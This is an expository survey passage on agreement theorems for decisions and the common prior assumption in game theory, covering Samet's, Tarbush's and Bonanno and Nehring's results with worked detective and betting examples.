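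People also violate the sure-thing principle when their decision cannot affect the uncertain event. *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* describes people who would choose an option whether or not an event happened, but for a different reason in each case. When they do not know whether it happened, they may lack a clear reason to choose that option and choose something else.

### The theorem of Bacharach and Cave

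Cave (1983), in *Learning to agree*, and Bacharach (1985), in *Some extensions of a claim of Aumann in an axiomatic model*, independently proved the theorem for decisions. They use a decision rule, which gives a decision for every set of states. We read it as what to do if all you know is that the actual state is in that set. The theorem has two assumptions:

1. People are like-minded, meaning that they all use the same rule.
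2. The rule satisfies the sure-thing principle. If it gives the same decision for each of several sets that do not overlap, it also gives that decision for their union.

Then, if the decisions of like-minded people are common knowledge, those decisions are the same. Let M be the cell of the meet that contains the actual state. Person 1 makes the same decision in all of her cells inside M, and these cells together make up M, so the rule gives her decision for M. By the same argument, the rule gives person 2's decision for M. The rule gives only one decision for M, so the two decisions are equal.

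An analyst can therefore check decisions with the same three steps as probabilities.

Many rules satisfy the sure-thing principle. One is to choose the option with the highest expected payoff under a fixed prior. Another, which uses no probabilities, is to choose the option whose worst possible result is best. This rule satisfies the principle because an option with the best worst case in each of two sets of states also has the best worst case in their union.

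The analyst has to describe decisions in enough detail. Suppose two detectives, Alice and Bob, can order a laboratory test that would show whether a suspect is guilty. Alice already knows, so she never orders the test, but Bob does not know and always orders it. If the analyst records only whether each detective orders the test, they seem to disagree openly. But Alice's decision is either "arrest without a test" or "release without a test", depending on what she knows. Bob cannot tell which, so her decision is not common knowledge.

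### Situations the model cannot contain

In 1990 Yoram Moses and Gal Nachum objected that the theorem applies the rule to sets of states that do not describe anything a person could know. *Agreeing to disagree with generalised decision functions* (Tarbush 2011) illustrates the problem with a coin in a box. Alice can look into the box. Bob cannot, but he knows she can. The states are heads and tails. Alice's cells are {heads} and {tails}, and Bob's only cell contains both states.

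The proof relies on what Alice would do if she knew only that the state was heads or tails. But in both states she knows which side is up. If her cell contained both, she would know that she knew which side was up without knowing which side it was.

Samet (2010) shows in *Agreeing to disagree: The non-probabilistic case* that the same problem arises in every partition model. Suppose a person knows some fact in one state but not in another. In the second state she knows that she does not know it, because people in partition models know what they do not know. She does not know this in the first state, because it is false there. Each state therefore gives her some knowledge that she lacks in the other, so nobody in a partition model knows strictly less in one state than in another. This means the sure-thing principle compares a person's actual knowledge with a situation that the model cannot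 contain.

Like-mindedness has a similar flaw. It requires Alice's rule to specify what she would do if her cell were one of Bob's, but that cell may imply things about her knowledge that would be false if the cell were hers.

These problems do not affect Aumann's theorem, because a prior gives the event a probability conditional on M whether or not anyone could know only M. With decisions, we have only the rule, and it is hard to say what the rule means for M if no one could know only M.

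Moses and Nachum also gave an example in which a rule seems to satisfy the principle but allows open disagreement. One of three suspects, A, B and C, committed a murder, and the police school teaches this rule:

- If you know who did it, indict that person.
- If you have ruled out exactly one suspect, arrest whichever of the other two comes first in the alphabet.
- If you cannot rule anyone out, arrest nobody.

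If we describe a state only by naming the murderer, the rule satisfies the principle trivially, because it never gives the same decision for two sets that do not overlap. It gives "arrest A" for both {A, B} and {A, C}, but both sets contain A.

Now suppose that Detective Columbo has ruled out either B or C, and Detective Maigret has no clues but knows this about Columbo. A full description of the states must include what Columbo has learned:

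| State | Murderer | Columbo has ruled out | Columbo's decision | Maigret's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | Arrest A | Arrest nobody |
| 2 | B | C | Arrest A | Arrest nobody |
| 3 | A | B | Arrest A | Arrest nobody |
| 4 | C | B | Arrest A | Arrest nobody |

Columbo's cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and Maigret has a single cell. Their decisions differ even though both are common knowledge. Columbo's cells no longer overlap, so the rule now violates the principle. Whether a rule passes can therefore depend on how the analyst describes the states.

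Moses and Nachum proposed applying the rule only to information relevant to the decision, and extending the principle to overlapping sets. Since the rule gives "arrest A" for both {A, B} and {A, C}, it would then have to give "arrest A" when nobody has been ruled out. Aumann and Hart give another formulation that avoids the flaw in *Agreeing on Decisions*. According to Tarbush, this formulation assumes that what people know about one another's knowledge does not affect their decisions.

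### Comparing two people in the same state

Samet's solution compares two people in one state instead of one person in two states. Alice is at least as informed as Bob in a state if she knows everything he knows there, which means her cell lies inside his. Bob knows that she is at least as informed if this is true in every state he considers possible. In that case, his cell is a union of her cells.

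Samet's version of the sure-thing principle is that if Bob knows that Alice is at least as informed as he is, and knows her decision, he makes the same decision. Samet illustrates this by changing the detective story. Bob and Alice collect all their evidence together until he goes home at five each day, and then she works alone into the night. Bob does not know what she finds, but if he knows whom she has decided to arrest, he knows that he would have made the same decision with her evidence, so he makes it too.

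This principle concerns only decisions in situations that the model includes. It also implies that two people with the same information make the same decision, so like-mindedness need not be a separate assumption. Maigret violates the principle because he arrests nobody, even though he knows that Columbo is better informed and will arrest A.

The principle is not enough for an agreement theorem, because people may never be in a position to apply it. Suppose Alice and Bob are looking for a stolen coin that is in one of five boxes. As in the five-box example, Alice's cells are {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, and Bob's are {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5}. Alice always arrests the butler and Bob always arrests the gardener. Neither ever knows that the other is at least as well informed. For example, when Alice's cell is {1, 2, 3}, the coin could be in box 3, and then Bob would not have ruled out boxes 4 and 5, as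 she has. The principle therefore never applies to them, so they satisfy it and still disagree openly.

Samet therefore adds a second requirement. Suppose somebody joins the group and, in every state, every existing member knows everything the newcomer knows. It must be possible to choose decisions for the newcomer so that the enlarged group still satisfies the principle. In the story, the newcomer is Detective E.P. Dummy, who trained at the same academy as Alice and Bob and gets all his information from television. Everybody knows this, so Alice and Bob have no reason to change their decisions when they hear that he has joined the case. Samet adds only someone like Dummy because a better-informed newcomer might give them a reason.

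Alice and Bob fail this requirement in the example with the stolen coin. Dummy cannot rule out any box. He knows that Alice is at least as well informed as he is and will arrest the butler, so he should arrest the butler. For the same reason, he should copy Bob and arrest the gardener, so no single decision satisfies the principle.

### The proof

Samet's theorem says that if a group meets both requirements and its members' decisions are common knowledge, the decisions are the same. The proof generalises the argument about Dummy:

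1. Add a person whose partition is the meet. He knows an event exactly when it is common knowledge among the others.
2. Everyone's cell lies inside the cell of the meet that contains it. So in every state everyone is at least as informed as he is, and he knows this.
3. By the second requirement, we can choose decisions for him that satisfy the principle.
4. Suppose it is common knowledge that person 1 makes decision d₁ and person 2 makes decision d₂. Then he knows both decisions.
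5. By the principle, his own decision is d₁, and it is also d₂. Since he makes only one decision in each state, d₁ = d₂.

In Aumann's theorem, everyone's probability has to match that of an imaginary onlooker. The proof for decisions uses a similar onlooker, who has a decision instead of a probability.

Aumann's theorem is a special case in which the decision is to state the probability of an event. Suppose everyone's probabilities come from a common prior that gives every cell positive probability. If Bob knows that Alice is at least as informed as he is, his cell consists of whole cells of hers. If she gives the event probability q in each of those cells, his probability is also q, because it is a weighted average of hers. The same is true of anyone who joins the group and uses the common prior, so both requirements hold.

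Samet's requirements become less plausible if people can be certain of falsehoods. Tarbush (2011), in *Generalisation of Samet's (2010) agreement theorem*, describes two people who are always certain of opposite things. Suppose one is certain that it will rain and the other that it will stay dry. If we add a third person who considers both possible, the requirements imply that he must make the same decision as each of them. The first two must then make the same decision as each other, even about whether to take an umbrella, so people who act sensibly on opposite certainties violate the requirements.

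### Open agreement as a sure-thing principle

Samet's requirements are sufficient to rule out open disagreement, but they leave open what its absence amounts to. In *The impossibility of agreeing to disagree*, Samet (2022) answers this by restating the sure-thing principle in terms of a person's ken, meaning everything she knows. In Savage's story, the businessman will know tomorrow either that the Democrat won or that the Republican won. What he knows today is exactly what these two kens have in common, which includes that one of the two candidates will win. If he would buy with either ken, the winner's name cannot be relevant, so what he knows today must be enough to justify buying.

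Samet then extends this reasoning to two people, Adam and Eve, neither of whom needs to be better informed than the other. Suppose Adam would make the same decision with any of several kens, and Eve would make the same decision with any of several kens of her own. If what Adam's kens have in common is the same as what Eve's have in common, then Adam's decision must be the same as Eve's, even if nobody could have the common part alone as a ken.

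Samet proves that this extended principle holds exactly when Adam and Eve cannot have common knowledge of different decisions. The proof translates kens into cells. An event belongs to every ken in a collection exactly when it contains all the corresponding cells, so two collections of kens have the same common part exactly when their cells have the same union. If one collection is Adam's and the other is Eve's, that union consists of whole cells of each person, and therefore of whole cells of the meet. If each person makes a single decision throughout it, both decisions are common knowledge there. Conversely, wherever both decisions are common knowledge, the cell of the meet is a union of Adam's cells and also of Eve's. The corresponding kens form two collections with the same common part, and each person makes a single decision across their own collection.

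In the stolen coin example, all Alice knows in both of her cells is that the coin is in one of the boxes, and the same is true of Bob. If Alice always arrests the butler, the extended principle implies that this fact alone justifies arresting him. If Bob always arrests the gardener, the principle implies that the same fact justifies arresting the gardener.

Samet describes the earlier requirements as stronger than the absence of open disagreement. For two people in a partition model, however, the conditions are equivalent. Suppose Adam and Eve never openly disagree, and they are joined by Dummy, who knows nothing that either of them does not know. If one of them makes the same decision throughout Dummy's cell, Dummy can copy it. If both do, their decisions are common knowledge there and therefore equal, so Dummy can copy both. The principle also holds between Adam and Eve. If Adam knows Eve's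 decision and knows that she is at least as informed as he is, both their decisions are common knowledge and therefore equal. So for two people, checking whether some decision suits Dummy is the same as checking for open disagreement.

### Adding the missing situations

Tarbush (2013), in *Agreeing on decisions*, keeps the original form of the sure-thing principle and adds the missing situations to the model. On this view, the principle is about what a person would do if she knew less. For each person and each union of her cells, Tarbush adds a copy of every state. In the copies of the states in that union, she considers the whole union possible, while everyone else has the same beliefs as before. Tarbush calls this being "secretly" more ignorant. Nobody in an original state considers any copy possible, so the copies don't change what people actually know.

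Each person's rule now needs to cover only unions of her own cells, and for each such union there is a copy in which it describes her beliefs. Two people are like-minded if their rules agree on every set that both rules cover. M is a union of cells for each person, so both rules cover it, and the proof is then the same as Bacharach and Cave's.

The coin in the box shows a drawback of this construction. In the copy where Alice has not looked, she considers heads and tails possible. Both are original states, in which she knows which side is up. So she believes that she knows which side is up, but she does not. The construction replaces the contradiction that Moses and Nachum found with a false belief about her own mind, in a situation that never occurs. Tarbush leaves open whether another construction could avoid this.

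### What the decisions do not reveal

An open difference in decisions is weaker evidence of inconsistent beliefs than an open difference in probabilities. Suppose two doctors both think a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease. One operates whenever the chance is above 40%, and the other only when it is above 60%. They openly make different decisions, although their beliefs are the same. Before treating different decisions as evidence against a common prior, an analyst has to establish that the people involved want the same things and weigh risks in the same way.

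Matching decisions also reveal less about the doctors' beliefs than matching probabilities do. Suppose both doctors operate when they think the chance of disease is above 40%. If it is common knowledge that one puts the chance at 50% and the other at 90%, both will operate, even though common knowledge of these different probabilities is impossible under a common prior that gives their situation positive probability.

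The theorem that either a common prior or an agreeable bet exists also has no equivalent for decisions. Its proof adds, scales and shares out payments, and we can't do this with arrests or operations. People whose decisions never openly differ may not even have a prior, since people who only compare worst cases use no probabilities.

An analyst who can choose the decision people face can detect some inconsistencies that a fixed decision would miss. In the altered five-box example, no event reveals the inconsistency. But suppose we offer each person a choice between the two sides of the agreeable bet found earlier. Person 1 always chooses the side that receives $7 if the coin is in box 2, and person 2 always chooses the other side. Their choices openly differ even though they have the same aim, which shows that they have no common prior. For two people, Bonanno and Nehring's result implies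 that some such choice exists whenever there is no common prior.

When more than two people lack a common prior, their choices may not reveal it, whatever decision they face. Take the earlier example of three people who have no common prior although any two of them do. Suppose that all three always choose the option with the highest expected payoff, and that each option pays everyone the same. If their choices are common knowledge, any two of them must choose alike because those two have a common prior, so all three choose alike.

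## What a common prior says about a group

An analyst who finds that a group has no common prior still has to decide whether anything is wrong with that. Economists have long disagreed about whether rational people ought to share a prior. In the 1990s some also asked whether the assumption of a common prior means anything if that prior never described anyone's beliefs.

### The Harsanyi doctrine

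Harsanyi assumed a common prior in his original models of types, published in 1967–68. This assumption, which became known as the Harsanyi doctrine, holds that people's beliefs should differ only because their information differs. Lehrer and Samet explain that if two people know the same things but believe different things, their beliefs conflict. When two people know different things, their beliefs are consistent if they held the same beliefs at an earlier time when they knew the same things and have since only conditioned on what they learned.

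We already hold a single person to this standard. If a woman thought yesterday that rain was 30% likely and today thinks it is 60% likely, we expect her to have learned something overnight. Bonanno and Nehring observe that hardly anyone disputes the standard for one person, who meets it by updating through conditioning if she forgets nothing. But her reason for respecting her own earlier opinion may not apply to a stranger's.

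Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon priors require origin disputes*, tries to argue for common priors by asking where people think their priors came from. Suppose two sisters have seen the same evidence about a harvest, but one is more hopeful. If they both attribute this to a chance difference in temperament unrelated to harvests, the hopeful sister has to admit that she could easily have been the gloomy one, with the harvest no less likely to be good. Hanson argues that she cannot consistently think this and keep her prior. To keep it, she must believe that her prior would have been different only if the chances had been different, and that her sister's prior does not track the chances in this way. So if the sisters agree closely enough about the origins of their priors, their priors must be the same. The argument does not apply to people who disagree about those origins, for example because each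 thinks that her own training was better.

Much of game theory depends on the common prior assumption. Aumann claimed in 1987 that equilibrium is "an unavoidable consequence" of a Bayesian view of the world, in which people have probabilities for everything they are unsure of. Hédoin (2016) points out in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* that this claim also requires a common prior.

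### Two objections

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists let people have their own tastes but not their own probabilities. In Savage's theory of choice, we work out both from one person's decisions alone. A defender of the common prior can answer that evidence bears on probabilities and not on tastes, but conditioning is only a rule for updating a probability on evidence, and it doesn't determine where the probability should start.

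Hellman, following Morris, rejects another worry among economists, that anything could happen in a model without a common prior. The results on differing priors support him. For instance, people who have already made every bet they want to make do not trade on later news, however different their priors are.

Gul (1998) made a more radical objection in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, arguing that neither of two readings of the model supports Aumann's claim about equilibrium. In the first reading, the states record only present beliefs, so the stage before anyone learned anything is meaningless, and so is a prior that describes it. Bonanno and Nehring quote an earlier version, in which Gul wrote that "we do not know what it is that we would be accepting" if we accepted a common prior.

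Gul's rain example shows the difficulty. Suppose it is raining and person 2 gives rain a probability of 0.4. The model must still include dry states, because person 2 thinks it may be dry, and states in which he gives rain a probability of 0.5, because person 1 thinks he might do so. If nobody was ever in a position to wonder which of the four states would come about, a prior over them would not describe beliefs that anyone ever held.

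The second reading assumes there really was an earlier stage. Gul calls this reading distinctively non-Bayesian and considers the common prior problematic here too. Another problem is that each state in Aumann's model includes what the players do, so a player's prior must assign probabilities to her own actions. We could not discover those probabilities by offering her bets, because she could win a bet that she will choose the top row simply by choosing it.

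Aumann replied in the same year. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* quotes a typical sentence from the reply, in which Aumann says the assumption expresses the idea that "differences in probabilities should reflect differences in information only". This restates the doctrine, but an answer to Gul's objection also has to explain what the assumption requires of people who never had the same information.

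### What the betting theorem settles

A finite model has either a common prior or an agreeable bet. A group in such a model therefore has a common prior exactly when no bet attracts everyone in every state, a condition that refers only to what the members believe now. Morris had published a version of this theorem four years before Gul's comment. Bonanno and Nehring remark that the critics did not seem to notice its relevance, and that Morris had not discussed the question either.

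The theorem does not show that rational people must have a common prior. In the four-state example with the bet (2, −1, 4, −3), neither person has made a mistake by their own standards, and each can think the other is wrong. If Morris is right that probabilities may be as personal as tastes, their bet is no more a sign of irrationality than a swap between someone who prefers apples and someone who prefers pears. To conclude from an agreeable bet that someone in the group is unreasonable, an analyst needs the Harsanyi doctrine or an argument like Hanson's.

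### Consistency as agreement

Bonanno and Nehring defend the common prior assumption for models with no earlier stage. In the simplest case, where everyone's beliefs are common knowledge, having a common prior just means having the same beliefs. They suggest that when some beliefs are private, it should mean that people agree on every aspect of their beliefs that is common knowledge.

The term "aspect" needs a definition, because some differences in belief can be common knowledge even among people with a common prior. Suppose a coin has landed, and person 2 has seen it but person 1 has not. If we measure a person's confidence as the gap between her probabilities for heads and tails, it is common knowledge that person 1's confidence is 0 and person 2's is 1. They may well have a common prior, since the difference arises only because person 2 has looked.

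Bonanno and Nehring exclude such cases by requiring that if two distributions share an aspect, any weighted average of them shares it too. The probability of an event and the expected value of an asset meet this requirement. Confidence does not, because certainty of heads and certainty of tails both have confidence 1, but their average is an even chance, which has confidence 0. Bonanno and Nehring prove that two people have no open disagreement about any aspect that meets the requirement if and only if some common prior gives positive probability to the part of the model that matters at the actual state.

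They propose treating this kind of agreement as the basic idea and the prior as a mathematical way of expressing it. This gives "consistent" a clear meaning for two people. They still have doubts about larger groups.

One of their results also helps an analyst locate an inconsistency. If we require the common prior to give positive probability to each person's actual type, then a group is consistent exactly when every member is certain that it is. If the group is inconsistent, at least one member's own beliefs, including her beliefs about the others, are enough to show it. In the rain example, person 1 knows all the types that she and person 2 could have, so she could run the test herself and find that the two of them fail it.

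### An observer who could agree with everyone

Nehring (2003), in *Common Priors For Like-Minded Agents*, starts instead from the idea that two people are like-minded if they would have the same beliefs once they knew both of their types. Like-minded people need not have a common prior. The two people in the rain example don't have one, but they are like-minded because person 1's type determines the weather and person 2's type is his figure, so anyone who knew both types would know the state.

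Nehring adds an outside observer. It is common knowledge that she is like-minded with the members of the group and that her beliefs carry no information about them. He proves that her beliefs, suitably conditioned, are then a common prior for the group. In the simplest case, she has no private information and considers every type possible. If she learned person 1's type, she would have to agree with person 1, so conditioning her beliefs on any cell of person 1's partition gives person 1's beliefs in that cell. Her beliefs are therefore a prior for person 1 and, by the same argument, for everyone else.

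On this account, a group is consistent if an impartial stranger could adopt any member's beliefs after learning that member's type. Whether we should expect such a stranger to exist depends on how far people accept each other's ways of weighing evidence. Nehring also models this, deriving like-mindedness from people's judgements about whether each other's attitudes are reasonable. Someone who thinks several attitudes can be reasonable would put weaker limits on those judgements than someone who thinks only one can.

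### What a finite number of questions can reveal

The betting test starts from a complete model, but an analyst may have only some statements about what people believe and what they think others believe. *Characterizing the Common Prior Assumption* (Halpern 2000) uses a formal language for describing beliefs to study how much an analyst can infer from such statements. For finite models, statements in this language are enough to tell whether a model has a common prior, and the relevant ones describe disagreements about expected values. For infinite models, no statement in the language can distinguish those with a common prior from those without one.

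Halpern also found axioms that imply every statement true in all models with a common prior. The same axioms work for finite and infinite models, so some infinite models have no common prior but satisfy everything the language can express about having one. A review of the published version compares these models to nonstandard models of the real numbers, which share every property of the real numbers that a certain language can express. The review suggests using the first approach when the whole model is available, and the axioms when only some facts about it are.

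Lipman found a limit that also applies to finite models. A person's first-order beliefs are about the facts, her second-order beliefs are about the facts and other people's first-order beliefs, and so on. Lipman's result covers finite models in which nobody considers a state possible that somebody would rule out if it were the actual state. For any such model and any order, however high, there is another finite model with a common prior and a state where everyone's beliefs up to that order match those in the original model.

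In Lipman's example, person 1 owns an asset that is worth either $1 or $2. She assigns probability 2/3 to the $1 value, person 2 assigns it 1/3, and both probabilities are common knowledge. The two have no common prior. She expects the asset to be worth $1.33 and he expects $1.67, so both would like him to buy it for $1.50.

We make four copies of each state to match the first two orders of belief. The asset is worth $1 in L1 to L4 and $2 in H1 to H4. The common prior gives all eight states the same probability.

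| Person | Cell | Probability that the asset is worth $1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {L1, L2, H1} | 2/3 |
| 1 | {L3, L4, H2} | 2/3 |
| 1 | {H3, H4} | 0 |
| 2 | {L1, H1, H2} | 1/3 |
| 2 | {L2, H3, H4} | 1/3 |
| 2 | {L3, L4} | 1 |

Suppose the state is L1. Person 1 says 2/3 and person 2 says 1/3. Each is certain of the other's figure, because that figure is the same in all three states he or she considers possible. An interviewer who asked only about the asset and the other person's figure would get the same answers as in the original example. A third round of questions would reveal a difference. Person 1 thinks the state may be L2, where person 2 would think she might know the asset is worth $2. She therefore gives probability 1/3 to his being unsure of her figure.

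With more copies, the difference first appears in a later round. Matching ten orders of belief takes 2,048 states. No finite model can match every order, because the full list of beliefs about beliefs determines whether there is a common prior.

In the eight-state model, the sale at $1.50 unravels as the earlier bets did, starting from the two cells in which someone knows what the asset is worth. Only the cells {L1, L2, H1} and {L1, H1, H2} are left, so the sale could go through only at L1 or H1. The asset is worth $1.50 on average in those two states, so neither trader expects to gain. Lipman concludes that two well-known exceptions to the no-trade theorem are really the same. Trade that is possible because people lack a common prior looks, up to any finite order of belief, like trade that is possible because something is not quite common knowledge.

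An interview of fixed length can therefore rule out a common prior only in special cases. In one such case, a person is certain that the asset is worth $1 and certain that the other person gives this probability 0. Otherwise the result of the betting test depends on the partitions. Lipman's first model gives each person a single cell, which makes both figures common knowledge. An analyst can defend this assumption if the two people announced their figures in front of each other. If she has no such grounds for it, "no common prior" may only mean that her model leaves out some remote doubt.

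A record of many rounds can help distinguish the two models when an interview cannot. However many orders of belief the larger model matches, its common prior gives probability 1/4 to states in which person 1 is certain that the asset is worth $2, while in the original model she is never certain of this. If the same situation arose repeatedly and she gave the low value probability 2/3 every time, the larger model would soon look implausible.

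### Consistent beliefs instead of a common prior

As a contribution to the debate between Gul and Aumann, Hellman and Pintér propose that economists speak of consistent beliefs instead of a common prior, or of strongly consistent beliefs for the version with full support. If there was no earlier stage, they say, a prior is at most a convenient fiction. In their infinite examples, two groups can have the same common priors although only one has an acceptable bet, so even as a fiction a common prior does not always show whether a group has such a bet.

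Those examples concern only the full-support version. For the basic version, Hellman and Pintér proved earlier that if no bet guarantees everyone a minimum expected gain, some finitely additive distribution is a common prior. They also accept that in every finite model, strongly consistent beliefs can be derived from a shared distribution. Most people who run these tests will use a finite model, and the distribution gives them an easily checked proof of consistency.

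Sometimes there really was an earlier stage, as in the betting experiments. Hellman and Pintér agree that priors then have a clear meaning, because we could have discovered them by offering people bets at the time.

Calling a group inconsistent suggests that someone in it has reasoned badly, which the betting theorem does not show. "No common prior" sounds more technical, but it leaves open whether the group's members were entitled to start with different priors.
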